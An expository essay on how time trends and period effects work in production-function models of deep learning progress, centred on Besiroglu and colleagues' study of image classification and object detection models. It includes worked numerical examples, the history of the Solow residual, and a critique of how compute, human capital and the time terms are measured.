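# Time trends in production-function models of deep learning progress

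## What a time term in a production function measures

A production function is an equation that gives output as a function of inputs such as capital and labour. Economists fit production functions to data on firms, industries or countries to learn how much each input contributes. Many of these equations also contain a time term, a variable for the date. Its coefficient measures how output changes from year to year when measured inputs stay the same, which is not necessarily the pace of technical progress.

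Researchers now use the same method on deep learning, the kind of AI that trains neural networks with many layers. Here, output means better models, capital means computing power, and labour means researchers' work. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, fitted such equations to models published between 2012 and 2021 for image classification (naming what a picture shows) and object detection (finding and naming the separate things in it). Only some of their equations include a time term. How to interpret that term depends on how the equation works, which is easiest to see in an example without AI.

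### Elasticities and a trend in a small example

The most common form is the Cobb-Douglas function, after Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas, who introduced it in the 1920s:

$$Y = A\,K^{\alpha}L^{\beta}$$

Y is output, K is capital and L is labour. A stands for productivity, meaning whatever else makes output higher or lower. The exponents are elasticities: α is the percentage change in output that goes with a 1% change in capital, and β is the same for labour. To let productivity drift at a steady rate λ, write A as $A_0e^{\lambda t}$, with t the date in years. Taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum:

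$$\log Y = \log A_0 + \alpha\log K + \beta\log L + \lambda t$$

This is linear in the unknowns, so an ordinary regression can estimate α, β and λ. Here are invented figures for five plants:

| Plant | Year | Capital | Labour | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100.0 |
| 2 | 0 | 200 | 100 | 123.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 100 | 200 | 151.6 |
| 4 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 122.1 |
| 5 | 10 | 200 | 200 | 227.9 |

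Plant 2 differs from plant 1 only in having twice the capital. The log of its output is higher by 0.208 and the log of its capital by 0.693, so the elasticity of capital is 0.208/0.693, or 0.30. Plant 3 has twice the labour instead, and the same calculation gives an elasticity of labour of 0.416/0.693, or 0.60. Plant 4 has the same capital and labour as plant 1, but ten years later, and the log of its output is higher by 0.200, so λ is 0.02, or about 2% a year. Plant 5 provides a check on these estimates, since 0.208 + 0.416 + 0.200 = 0.824, which is the log of 2.279.

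Real data never fit the equation exactly, so the regression coefficients are those that bring it closest to all the rows together. Each coefficient has a standard error, which measures how far off the estimate may be because of chance. Researchers call a coefficient statistically significant when data with no such effect would rarely produce one so large, by convention less than 5% of the time.

The 0.02 comes entirely from plant 4 making more than plant 1 with the same capital and labour. Nothing in the table explains the difference, and a smaller standard error would only make the 2% more certain.

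### When the output is new knowledge

Growth theorists apply the same form to research. In an idea production function the output is new knowledge, and the existing stock of knowledge joins the inputs. Besiroglu and colleagues write it as

$$\dot{A} = B\,A^{\theta}S^{\gamma}C^{\beta}$$

A is now the stock of knowledge, and the dot marks its increase per unit of time. S is the human capital of the scientists (their research input, adjusted for quality), C is computational capital, and B is a constant. β is now the elasticity of capital, and γ is the elasticity of human capital.

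The exponent θ, the spillover parameter, measures how strongly the existing stock of knowledge helps or hinders the production of new knowledge. Earlier discoveries make later ones easier if θ is above zero and harder if it is below zero, as would happen if researchers found the easy ideas first. Besiroglu and colleagues set θ at 1/2 for their growth calculations, in line with their survey of earlier estimates. At that value, doubling the stock lets the same scientists and computers produce 41% more new knowledge, but the stock's proportional growth rate falls by 29% because the stock is twice as large.

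That growth rate is what their regressions try to explain. Dividing both sides by A and taking logs gives, apart from a constant,

$$\log g = (\theta-1)\log A + \gamma\log S + \beta\log C$$

where g is the growth rate of knowledge. A time term added to this equation does a different job from the one in the plant example. There, λ was growth in output. Here the left side is already a growth rate, so the time coefficient measures whether that rate rises or falls at given inputs. If knowledge grows by 10% in some year, a coefficient of 0.03 means roughly 10.3% the next year from the same scientists and computers. A fixed team with fixed machines goes on making discoveries every year in this model without any time term at all, and the equation credits those discoveries to the team and the machines.

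In the textbook version of the model nothing happens by itself. B does not change, and in the long run knowledge grows at the rate

$$g^{*} = \frac{\beta+\gamma}{1-\beta-\theta}\,n$$

where n is the growth rate of the population, from which the researchers come. (The formula assumes that β + θ is below 1, which keeps growth from exploding.) Set n to zero and long-run growth is zero too. A time term amounts to letting B drift, which is a real addition to the theory and needs a reason.

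Nobody observes the stock A directly, and it grows over time. If it grows at a steady rate g, log A rises by g each year, and the term (θ − 1) log A changes by (θ − 1)g. If the equation has no separate measure of A, its time coefficient will include this change along with any drift in B.

### From Tinbergen's trend to Solow's residual

Economists fitted time trends in production functions for decades before deep learning. Griliches (1995), in *The Discovery of the Residual*, traced the idea from a 1937 paper by Morris Copeland to its settled form in 1957. Douglas's studies mostly compared units at a single date, so there was no change over time for a trend to capture. Once data covering many years became available, it was, as Griliches put it, "an obvious generalization to add trend-like terms" and let the function shift over time.

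Hulten (2001), in *Total Factor Productivity*, traces the link between the production function and productivity back at least to the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen in 1942. Tinbergen later described that work as a theory of trend movements and a theory of development in embryo. It was published in German and did not appear in English until 1959.

Robert Solow's contribution of 1957 was a way to measure the growth of productivity without estimating any exponents. Suppose firms pay each input what its last unit adds to output. Then an input's share of total income equals its elasticity, and statisticians can read income shares off the national accounts. Solow subtracted the growth of each input, weighted by its share, from the growth of output:

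$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \frac{\dot Y}{Y} - s_K\frac{\dot K}{K} - s_L\frac{\dot L}{L}$$

A is productivity, as in the plant example. In an economy that grows by 3% a year, capital might receive 30% of income and grow by 4%, while labour receives 70% and grows by 1%. Capital then contributes 1.2 percentage points of the growth and labour 0.7, which leaves 1.1 points. Economists call this remainder the Solow residual.

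The residual and the time coefficient both describe what the inputs leave unexplained, but the residual is calculated separately for each year and can change sharply between years. A linear time term fits a straight line to the unexplained part and leaves deviations from that line in the error term. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, list both among the usual treatments of the productivity term. The remaining option on their list makes productivity depend on inputs such as researchers and laboratory equipment, as an idea production function does.

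A year before Solow's paper, *Resource and Output Trends in the United States Since 1870* (Abramovitz, 1956) showed how large the share of growth not explained by inputs could be. Between the decades 1869–78 and 1944–53, US net national product per head roughly quadrupled, while labour and capital per head, weighted by what each earned in the 1920s, rose by only 14%. Productivity had to rise by about 250% to account for the difference, or by 175% with weights from the 1870s.

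Because economists knew little about what makes productivity rise, Abramovitz took productivity's share in growth as "some sort of measure of our ignorance" rather than as a triumph of technology. He thought the result was sobering for students of growth but also useful, because it indicated where they should look next. In a later essay, *Search for the Sources of Growth*, he added that the residual had clearly never measured the advance of applied knowledge alone, and he by then considered it a lower bound on economists' ignorance.

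### What a time coefficient may contain

A time term may measure autonomous progress, which is progress that would occur as time passes even if no input, measured or unmeasured, increased. Unmeasured inputs have to be included in this definition because progress that depends on increasing them would stop when they stopped growing. Hulten writes that, in theory, the productivity term captures only costless improvements, "the proverbial manna from heaven". Improvements from paid research appear in it only if the statistician has left that research out of the measured inputs.

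Clean examples of autonomous progress are hard to name. Abramovitz's closest example was the gradual growth of applied knowledge, which he thought resulted from human activity that involves no costly choice. A workforce of constant size that keeps getting better at its job without anyone paying for training would fit.

Much of what looks like an effect of time has a measurable cause. In his early research on the spread of hybrid corn, Griliches used a curve in which time was essentially exogenous, meaning that adoption simply rose as the years passed. He was not entirely happy with this, and in an appendix to his thesis he tried a version in which farmers adopt the corn faster when it is more profitable, driven by rising yields and a falling price. Where that version holds, time in the original curve was only a proxy for yields and prices.

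Inputs that nobody measured are the most familiar rival explanation. Abramovitz warned that conventional figures leave out spending on health, education, training and research, and that a count of hours misses changes in who is working. In the table above, suppose that training had made each worker of year 10 as productive as 1.4 workers of year 0. Plant 4 then really used 140 units of labour. With an elasticity of 0.60, the extra 40 units raise output by 22%, and the whole of the 2% a year disappears. (Dale Jorgenson and Griliches made a famous argument of this kind against the large residuals in 1967.)

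Douglas and Verstyuk ran into the problem when studying AI itself. They used Solow's shortcut to infer a capital elasticity of about 0.20 from payroll's share of the value added of American research organisations. Computing power has doubled roughly every two years, or five times in ten years. With an elasticity of 0.20, those five doublings would double output once. AI papers and patents have doubled at about that rate, once every ten years. Scores on machine learning benchmarks, the field's standard tests, have grown faster, and an index that Douglas and Verstyuk built from thousands of them doubled every 2.5 to 3 years.

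A time term would absorb the difference, making it look like progress that no input explains. They attribute the difference partly to undercounting the computers used in AI research. They had assumed that AI research uses a constant fraction of all American computing power, but Nvidia's revenue rose from 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022, which suggests that the fraction grew a great deal. They also mention more efficient algorithms and differences between the output measures. With a small sample of yearly figures, it is hard to say how much each of these matters.

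Deep learning also has subtler unmeasured inputs. Researchers share code and build on common software such as PyTorch, a programming library. That software took a great deal of labour to develop, which a measure based on each paper's authors does not include. The stock of knowledge from earlier research is another unmeasured input.

Errors in the equation can also produce a time coefficient, even when every input is measured perfectly. Abramovitz's example was returns to scale. If doubling all inputs more than doubles output, an analyst who assumes that output exactly doubles will mistake the extra output for productivity growth in any growing economy. The American economy grew about thirteenfold over the period Abramovitz studied.

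A wrong elasticity distorts the time coefficient in the same way, and deep learning is much more exposed to this error than ordinary industry because its inputs grow faster. Suppose the true elasticity of capital is 0.3 but the equation uses 0.2. If capital doubles every ten years, the missing 0.1 appears as a false trend of about 0.7% a year. Besiroglu and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used in milestone AI models doubles roughly every six months. At that rate, the same error produces a false trend of about 14% a year, so the time coefficient is reliable only if the elasticity is accurate.

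A regression gives a single time coefficient that can combine autonomous progress, uncounted inputs and errors in the formula. Its standard error shows how precisely the data estimate that coefficient, not how much each source contributes. Besiroglu and colleagues found a positive and significant trend for image classification but not for object detection. A significant trend of this sort may reflect progress that would have come without more compute or human capital, or it may show only that these inputs, as measured, do not account for everything that changed in those years.

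## Measuring progress, computing power and researchers' skill

The meaning of a time term depends on what the other variables in the equation measure and how well. For each deep learning model in their data, Besiroglu and colleagues needed to measure the progress it represented, the computing power used to train it, and the skill of the people who made it. Researchers usually publish a model's accuracy, but many publish little about the computing power they used, and none publish a measure of their own skill. The study first circulated in 2022 and later appeared in the journal Research Policy, according to Research Professional News' *AI can produce huge benefits in R&D efficiency, finds study* (2024).

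### The models in the data

The models come from two standard computer vision tests. ImageNet contains 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, and a model must classify images it did not see in training. MS COCO, a Microsoft dataset for object detection, contains 2.5 million labelled objects in 328,000 images. Besiroglu and colleagues would have preferred a wider range of tasks, but many deep learning papers omit even basic details of the computing they used. Some tasks, such as summarizing a picture in text, also have no single correct answer and so no objective score.

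They started with 46 publications that Thompson and other co-authors had gathered for an earlier study. They then added papers from 2012 onwards that they found on arXiv, a preprint server, and Papers with Code, a website that pairs papers with their software. They took only the best-performing model from each publication. They report a total of 151 models in the main text and 148 in an appendix. Their regressions use 136 models, 96 for image classification and 40 for object detection.

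The data include a model only if its authors reported enough to estimate its computing power. Besiroglu and colleagues suspect that such models tend to use more computing power than others, and to use it more efficiently, which would make computing power look more productive than it is. They expect this bias to be small, partly because leading conferences ask researchers for details of their hardware. But the checklist they cite, from the NeurIPS conference, dates from 2021, the last year of their data, so it offers little reassurance about most of the sample.

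### Progress as a gain over earlier models

Accuracy is an awkward measure of technology because it stops at 100%, and because one more percentage point is harder to win at 98% than at 60%. Besiroglu and colleagues therefore assume that accuracy P depends on an unobserved level of technology A through a logistic function:

$$P = \frac{A}{1+A}$$

Solving for A gives P/(1 − P), the number of right answers for each wrong one. A is 1 at 50% accuracy, 4 at 80%, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%, so technology can keep growing at a steady rate while accuracy creeps towards its ceiling. Progress is the proportional growth of A between an earlier accuracy P₀ and the new accuracy P:

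$$g = \log\frac{P}{P_0} + \log\frac{1-P_0}{1-P}$$

The first term is the log of the factor by which accuracy rises, and the second is the log of the factor by which error falls. Suppose a new model reaches 80% accuracy where earlier ones reached 76%. The first term is log(80/76), or 0.051. Error falls from 24% to 20%, so the second term is log(24/20), or 0.182. The gain is their sum, 0.234 (the terms are rounded), which corresponds to a 26% rise in A, from 3.17 to 4.

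The same four percentage points are worth different amounts in different places:

| Accuracy | Rise in accuracy | Fall in error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 24% | 0.182 | 0.051 | 0.234 |
| 50% to 54% | 0.077 | 0.083 | 0.160 |
| 76% to 80% | 0.051 | 0.182 | 0.234 |
| 90% to 94% | 0.043 | 0.511 | 0.554 |

Gains in accuracy near either end of the scale count for more than gains in the middle. Besiroglu and colleagues wanted this weighting because they think the hardest parts of innovation are making initial headway on a problem and later perfecting the solution. Economists use similar curves for contests and armed conflicts, where outcomes also have a floor and a ceiling. The curve is still an assumption, and it affects the trend because accuracy rose over the years and another curve would weigh late gains differently against early ones.

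They also have a reason from machine learning itself. Many experiments have found that a model's error falls as a power of the computing power used, so that each tenfold increase cuts the error by about the same fraction. The logistic function reproduces this pattern. Leave out the scientists, as Besiroglu and colleagues do for this derivation, and the idea production function becomes a differential equation with the solution

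$$A = \left[(1-\theta)\int C^{\beta}\,dt\right]^{\frac{1}{1-\theta}}$$

apart from a constant of integration. At high accuracy the error rate 1 − P is close to 1/A. Multiplying computing power by k at every date therefore multiplies the error by

$$k^{-\beta/(1-\theta)}$$

With β at 0.15 and θ at 1/2, for example, ten times the computing power cuts the error in half. (Besiroglu and colleagues' own derivation arrives at an exponent of −β, because a step in the algebra loses the factor 1/(1 − θ). The relationship is a power law either way.)

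In theory, P₀ is the accuracy of the previous period, but in the data it is a baseline drawn from earlier models. Besiroglu and colleagues surveyed the models that researchers of the time compared their own work with and took their median performance. Machine learning researchers routinely report such comparisons, and an improvement over an existing design is close to what growth theorists mean by an addition to knowledge.

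But the formula does not adjust for the age of the baseline, which can vary. If the comparison models are a year old, a gain of 0.234 is one year's growth, and if they are two years old, it is only 0.117 a year. The gain also depends heavily on the baseline's level. Against a median of 74% instead of 76%, the same 80% model has a gain of 0.340, which is 46% larger. If researchers gradually began comparing their models with older or weaker ones, measured gains would rise over time even if the pace of progress stayed the same.

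### Models that did not beat the baseline

The regressions use the gain's logarithm, which is −1.45 for the 80% model. The logarithm is undefined if the gain is zero or negative, as when a model matches its baseline or scores 75% against a baseline of 76%.

Besiroglu and colleagues do not say what happened to models that failed to beat their baseline, or why the regressions contain 12 or 15 fewer models than the collection. Dropping the models that failed could account for the whole gap, but so could missing author records. There may also have been few such models to begin with, since researchers mostly publish work that improves on something. Still, a paper about small networks for mobile phones, for example, can be a real advance even if their accuracy is below the baseline, and this measure cannot record that kind of progress.

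If models were dropped because they failed to beat the baseline, the estimated elasticity of computing power is probably too low. A model trained with little computing power would usually gain little, so it would stay in the sample only if a good idea or good luck helped it beat the baseline. A model trained with a lot would stay in more easily. The remaining low-compute models would then be better than low-compute models in general, so the gap between them and high-compute models would look smaller than it is. The regressions leave out at most 10% of the collected models, which limits this bias unless other models were dropped before the count.

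Taking logs also gives a lot of influence to models that only just beat the baseline. Against a baseline of 76%, a model at 76.1% has a gain of 0.0055, whose log is −5.2. The log of the gain is −1.45 at 80% and −0.68 at 84%. The step from 76.1% to 80% is therefore nearly five times as large in the regression as the step from 80% to 84%, though most readers of the original papers would have found the two about equally impressive. Because there are only 40 object detection models, a few that barely beat the baseline could change the estimates.

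### Two ways to estimate training compute

Besiroglu and colleagues use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a model's final training run, as the capital input. When researchers did not publish this number, there are two ways to work it out from other details.

One is to count operations. In a forward pass, the network turns an example, such as an image, into a prediction. In the backward pass that follows, the training software calculates how each of the network's weights should change, which takes about twice as many operations. The two together cost about three forward passes, so

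$$\text{compute} = 3 \times \text{operations per forward pass} \times \text{examples} \times \text{epochs}$$

where an epoch is one run through the training set. An invented network that needs 8 billion operations per forward pass and goes through ImageNet's 1.28 million images 90 times would use about 2.8 × 10¹⁸ operations.

The other way starts from the hardware:

$$\text{compute} = \text{training time} \times \text{processors} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation}$$

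Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the processors reach in practice, and Besiroglu and colleagues take 30% as a reasonable baseline. If the invented network trained for two days on five processors, each with a peak speed of 10 trillion operations a second, this method gives about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. The researchers averaged the estimates from the two methods, and could also include papers that reported enough information for only one method.

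An error that multiplies every compute estimate by the same factor does not affect the estimated elasticity, because the regression uses logs and the constant absorbs the factor. Errors that differ from model to model obscure the relationship between compute and progress and pull the estimated elasticity towards zero. Besiroglu and colleagues argue that such errors have little effect because compute varies much more than utilisation does. This argument is more convincing for image classification, where compute spans four orders of magnitude, than for object detection, where it spans two. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of two is off by 7.5% of the full log range for image classification and 15% for object detection.

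The count also leaves out trial runs. Before the final run, researchers usually train many smaller versions to choose hyper-parameters, the settings that control how a network learns. If trial runs always took the same share of a project's compute, leaving them out would not affect the elasticity. Besiroglu and colleagues do not know whether large projects use a larger share of their compute on trials than small ones, but they expect the share to vary between projects, which adds noise and again lowers the estimated elasticity.

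Among the most compute-intensive models trained without extra data, the estimated doubling time for compute is 8.7 months in image classification and 9.0 months in object detection. Both estimates are rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.2 to 34.3 months for image classification and one almost as wide for object detection.

Data is just as necessary for deep learning, but these equations don't include its quantity. They include only a yes-or-no variable for whether researchers trained any part of a model on images from outside the standard training set, so a model trained on a million extra images counts the same as one trained on hundreds of millions. Another yes-or-no variable marks models that reimplement earlier work.

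### Turning a team's record into one number

Skill is the hardest of the inputs to measure. Many studies of science use the h-index, the largest number h such that a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. Citations take years to accumulate, so almost everyone has a low h-index early in their career, and junior researchers do much of the work in deep learning. Besiroglu and colleagues used 49,251 machine learning papers to train a neural network to produce a skill measure that would also work for junior researchers.

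For each paper, the network receives the recent h-indices, publication counts and citation counts of up to 20 authors. For longer author lists, Besiroglu and colleagues used the first 15 names and the last 5, since supervisors usually come last. The network also receives the number of authors, the publication date, the ranking of the authors' institutions, the grants those institutions received over five years, and how many authors work at universities, companies and government bodies. The grant data are incomplete because the team could match only 50.8% of institutions to funding records.

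All of this passes through 15 wide layers and then through a single unit, which outputs one number. The rest of the network uses only that number and the publication date to predict how many citations the paper will receive and how prestigious a journal or conference will publish it. The network can therefore predict well only if the number contains most of what the authors' records reveal about a paper's prospects. The last step of each prediction is an ordinary linear regression. Besiroglu and colleagues measured prestige with the SJR score, which rates a venue by its citations and gives more weight to citations from prestigious venues. They used the single number as their measure of human capital. They kept the papers that present the vision models out of the training data, then ran the trained network on those papers to get the number for each team.

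Besiroglu and colleagues tested their measure of human capital on 4,081 randomly chosen papers they had set aside. They report that it predicts more than 55% of the variation in these papers' citations and venue quality, four to five times as much as common measures such as the h-index and earlier citations. Their introduction puts the figure at 60–80%. Both figures look too high, because the chart behind the comparison shows correlation coefficients on an axis marked up to 0.6. The share of variation explained is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.55 explains only about 30%. The measure still does much better than the h-index.

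That comparison slightly favours the network, which receives far more information than the h-index contains. Besiroglu and colleagues therefore also compared the network with lasso regressions that used the same inputs. Lasso regressions are linear regressions that shrink the coefficients of unhelpful variables towards zero. The network's mean squared error was at least 40% lower for every outcome they compared. The network also kept its predictive power on 1,230 test papers whose authors each had at most two earlier publications, while most of the usual measures had little or none.

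The human capital number predicts citations and prestige well. It is less clear that it measures skill, and Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how closely citations follow scientific merit. A team at a famous, well-funded laboratory may be cited more because people watch that laboratory, which would raise the team's estimated human capital. The number also leaves out working time, so two teams with identical records get the same human capital even if one spent two months on its model and the other two years.

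Besiroglu and colleagues also note that human capital has no natural unit, which makes the size of their estimates hard to interpret. Changing the unit alone would not affect the elasticity, since doubling every team's score leaves the ratios between teams unchanged. Adding a constant to every score does change the ratios, but the linear regressions at the end of the network can still make exactly the same predictions of citations, so the training gives no reason to prefer one scale over the other. Suppose two teams score 2 and 4, and adding 10 to both gives 12 and 14. The difference between their logs falls from 0.693 to 0.154, so an elasticity of 0.30 on the first scale would have to be about 1.35 on the second to explain the same difference in progress.

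Besiroglu and colleagues plotted performance against each input separately. Performance rose with both compute and human capital, but the relationship with human capital was much weaker. Skill may matter less than computing power in this field, or the human capital measure, which was trained to predict citations, may just be a poor measure of skill.

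## Choosing how time enters the equation

Progress, training compute and human capital all changed between 2012 and 2021, so an analyst relating them in an equation has to choose how to treat time. The analyst can leave time out, add a linear trend, give each period its own intercept, or let a unit of compute become more effective over time. This choice affects the elasticities as well as the time coefficient, because it determines which differences between papers the regression uses to estimate them.

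### Trends and period effects

Leaving time out means assuming that the same compute and skill bring the same gain in any year. If that is wrong, the estimated elasticities include some of the effect of time. Suppose two papers from 2015 use 1 and 10 units of compute, and two papers from 2018 use 10 and 100. Within each year, the paper with ten times the compute has a 41% larger gain, which is an elasticity of 0.15. At equal compute, the gain is 35% larger in 2018 than in 2015. A regression on all four papers without a time term gives an elasticity of 0.215, which is too high because the later papers also used more compute.

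A linear trend solves the problem in this example. The elasticity returns to 0.15, and the trend coefficient is 0.10 a year. But a straight line fits well only if the change is steady, which it would not be if everyone adopted a new network design in the same year.

Period effects are more flexible. Each time window gets its own intercept, so the regression compares papers only with others from the same window. Anything those papers all share drops out, whether it is the stock of knowledge, the available software or a general decline in how well baselines are chosen. The intercepts can follow any path over time, but they don't show what caused it. Estimating each one also uses up some of the data, which matters when there are only 40 object detection papers.

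Baltagi and Griffin (1988), in *A General Index of Technical Change*, used period effects to study thirty electric utilities from 1951 to 1978. Their method requires data on several firms in every year, because a separate intercept for each year would fit a single firm's data perfectly and leave no variation for estimating the elasticities. The yearly values form an index of technical change, which they proposed using to study its causes.

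A linear trend is the special case in which this index rises by the same amount every year, so analysts can test it against the general version. Kumbhakar (2004), in *Productivity and Technical Change*, ran this test on data from 72 Japanese chemical firms from 1968 to 1987. He fixed the first three yearly values to set the scale, which left 17 for a linear trend to predict. His test compares the two models' log-likelihoods, which measure how well each model fits the data. The test statistic was 522, well above the 27.6 needed to reject the linear trend at the 5% level.

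Between 1981 and 1984, for example, the firms' productivity grew by 2.03% a year according to an index calculated directly from the data. The model with yearly values gave 2.06% and the trend model gave 1.08%, though the trend model came closer for 1969 to 1972. Economies of scale contributed more to growth than technical change in the trend models, but mostly less in the models with yearly values. In a study of deep learning, the estimated elasticity of compute could also shift depending on which model is used.

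By default, Besiroglu and colleagues use one-year period effects as a proxy for the unobserved stock of knowledge. They assume that all researchers draw on the same stock and that advances in one period are available to everyone in the next. This is reasonable because researchers in the field publish their papers and code freely. If some groups keep secrets, the period intercepts will not capture the advantage, because only part of the field has it. Besiroglu and colleagues expect such groups to be unusually skilled, in which case the benefit of the secrets would count as a return to human capital.

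### Progress that works like extra compute

Researchers often describe better algorithms as reducing the compute needed for a given result. If a new method reaches the same accuracy with half the operations, each operation achieves twice as much. Effective compute is measured compute multiplied by this improvement, and studies of language models that fit a year term usually express their results this way. Douglas and Verstyuk also treat algorithmic efficiency as capital-augmenting technical progress, since economists count software as capital.

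If the effectiveness of compute grows at a steady rate λ, effective compute is $e^{\lambda t}C$. In a Cobb-Douglas equation it enters as

$$(e^{\lambda t}C)^{\beta} = e^{\beta\lambda t}\,C^{\beta}$$

The right-hand side is ordinary compute multiplied by a neutral trend, meaning one that raises output by the same proportion whatever the inputs. After taking logs, the time coefficient is βλ. Suppose a regression finds a coefficient of 0.03, an elasticity of compute of 0.15 and an elasticity of human capital of 0.30. Each of these accounts then fits the data equally well:

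- the rate of progress drifts up by 3% a year, whatever the inputs
- compute becomes 20% more effective each year, since 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03
- researchers become 10% more effective each year, since 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03
- compute becomes 10% more effective each year, and a neutral drift adds another 1.5%

More data of the same kind will not help to choose among the equations, because they are algebraically identical. A change in the elasticity, β, could help. If β rose from 0.15 to 0.30, a 20% improvement in compute would add 0.06 a year instead of 0.03, while a neutral trend would stay the same. Comparing two tasks with different elasticities could also help, but only if algorithms save compute at the same rate in both, and there is no particular reason to expect that.

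### When compute and skill are not Cobb-Douglas

The accounts are equivalent because the Cobb-Douglas form fixes the elasticity of substitution at 1. This elasticity, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If σ is not 1, making compute more effective changes its value relative to skill, but a neutral trend does not.

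That might seem to solve the problem, but now the analyst has to estimate σ as well. Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez (1978), in *Measurement of the elasticity of factor substitution and bias of technical change*, proved that a time series of output, inputs and marginal products cannot identify σ by itself if technical change may favour one input over another. (An input's marginal product is what its last unit adds to output.) The standard equation with a constant σ shows why:

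$$\text{growth of } \frac{MP_C}{MP_S} = \left(1-\frac{1}{\sigma}\right)\lambda - \frac{1}{\sigma}\times \text{growth of } \frac{C}{S}$$

MP stands for marginal product, and λ is now the rate at which compute gains effectiveness relative to skill. Suppose compute per unit of skill grows by 10% a year and the relative marginal product of compute falls by 15%. A σ of 2/3 with no bias in technical change (λ = 0) produces exactly these figures, and so does a σ of 0.8 with λ at 10% a year. The analyst cannot use output growth to choose between them, because adjusting the overall pace of technical change can match it in either case.

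Identification therefore depends on an extra assumption. For instance, if λ is constant, the analyst can estimate σ by comparing years in which C/S grew at different speeds. *Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change* reports simulations in which such estimates worked under some conditions, and worked better when the analyst estimated the production function together with the equations that link marginal products to prices. But León-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2012) found that a wrong assumption about technical progress can substantially bias the estimates of both σ and productivity growth.

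Besiroglu and colleagues have one advantage over a single time series, because their data contain many papers from each period. Papers written at about the same time with different ratios of compute to skill can reveal something about σ without any comparison across years. They estimated it by adding a squared term to their equation:

$$\log g \approx (\theta-1)\log A + \gamma\log S + \beta\log C + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho\gamma\beta\,(\log S-\log C)^2$$

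with ρ = 1 − 1/σ. The squared term vanishes when σ is 1. Repeating the estimate on 10,000 random resamples of the data gave values of σ tightly clustered around 1, and slightly above it for the tasks with the most data.

If compute also gains effectiveness at the rate λ, replacing C with $e^{\lambda t}C$ adds the familiar βλt, a term in t² and

$$\rho\gamma\beta\lambda\,t\,(\log C-\log S)$$

This last term makes the elasticity of compute drift over time, which a neutral trend would not do. The published equations omit it, though Besiroglu and colleagues suggest studying whether the capital intensity of deep learning changes over time. If σ is 1, the term is zero and there is no drift. Evidence for the Cobb-Douglas form is therefore also evidence that one cannot tell from these data whether a trend comes from better use of compute.

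### Adding a trend to period effects

Besiroglu and colleagues estimate models for image classification (A), object detection (B) and the two tasks pooled (C). Models A1, B1 and C1 have no trend, while A2, B2 and C2 add a variable called "years from 2012". According to the appendix, all six contain period effects. The table uses six invented papers to show how a trend and period effects can conflict. Its last column is the log of each paper's gain after subtracting the contributions of compute and human capital.

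| Paper | Exact date, in years from 2012 | Whole years from 2012 | Adjusted log gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6 | −1.50 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 6 | −1.55 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 7 | −1.40 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 7 | −1.45 |
| 5 | 8.0 | 8 | −1.30 |
| 6 | 8.5 | 8 | −1.35 |

The yearly averages are −1.525, −1.425 and −1.325. With whole years and a single intercept, the trend is 0.10 a year.

If each year has its own intercept and the trend still uses whole years, the data cannot determine the trend. With a trend of zero, intercepts equal to the yearly averages fit as well as any line can. With a trend of 0.30, intercepts of −3.325, −3.525 and −3.725 give exactly the same predictions, and every other trend also has a matching set of intercepts. Statisticians call this perfect collinearity, and more data cannot remove it. Most statistical software drops one of the redundant variables. If it drops an intercept, the reported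 trend is the change between two particular years, divided by the time between them.

Exact dates make a unique estimate possible, but only from differences within each year. In every year of the example, the later paper appears half a year after the earlier one and its adjusted log gain is 0.05 lower, so the estimated trend is −0.10 a year. The previous estimate from the same six papers was +0.10. The sign changes because the yearly intercepts absorb the rise from one year to the next, leaving the trend coefficient to measure only change within a year.

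The length of the window also matters. With 18-month windows, papers 1 to 3 share one intercept and papers 4 to 6 share another, and the trend is +0.10 again. With six-month windows, every paper has its own intercept, so the trend can't be estimated. In the real data, the coefficient for object detection also changes sign, from −0.014 with six-month windows to 0.054 with 18-month ones.

A trend within windows could still be meaningful. Besiroglu and colleagues assume that differences between papers in the same window come from their inputs, not from growth in the stock of knowledge. They acknowledge that papers appear continuously, so a long window strains this assumption, while a short one contains too few papers for a precise estimate. A trend based on exact dates would relax the assumption by allowing knowledge to grow during the window, but it would not measure progress over the decade.

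It is unclear whether the models were estimated with a separate intercept for each time window. The appendix writes the period effects as φ′**1**, a list of intercepts multiplied by **1**. If **1** marks the window that a paper belongs to, the product is that window's intercept. If it is a column of ones, as the notation normally means, the product is the sum of all the intercepts, which is the same for every paper. Model A2 would then be an ordinary regression with one constant and a trend. The main text describes time-fixed effects, which favours separate intercepts.

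The standard errors favour a single constant. A trend's standard error is roughly

$$\frac{\text{typical error of the model}}{\sqrt{\text{number of papers}}\times\text{spread of the dates}}$$

where the spread is the standard deviation of the dates that remains after accounting for the other variables. The log-likelihood of A2 implies a typical error of about 0.37 in the log gain, and there are 96 papers. Within a calendar year, the spread cannot exceed half a year, even if half the papers came out on 1 January and the rest on 31 December. The standard error should therefore be at least 0.075. For papers spread evenly through the year it would be about 0.13.

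The published standard error is 0.014, close to the 0.015 or so expected for a trend across the whole decade, with a spread of around 2.5 years. The published figures for object detection and the pooled data are also far below what differences within a year could produce. Besiroglu and colleagues use a robust method that allows the typical error to vary between papers, so their results can differ from this rough formula, but a fivefold gap would be surprising.

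Their results for other window lengths complicate this. In the image classification model with a trend, the elasticity of compute is 0.100 with six-month windows and 0.154 with 18-month windows. If the model had only one constant and used exact dates, window length should make no difference. If it instead used whole-period dates and the software dropped a redundant intercept, that might explain both the small standard errors and the sensitivity to window length. The trend coefficients probably reflect changes between years more than changes within them, but the printed specification does not establish this.

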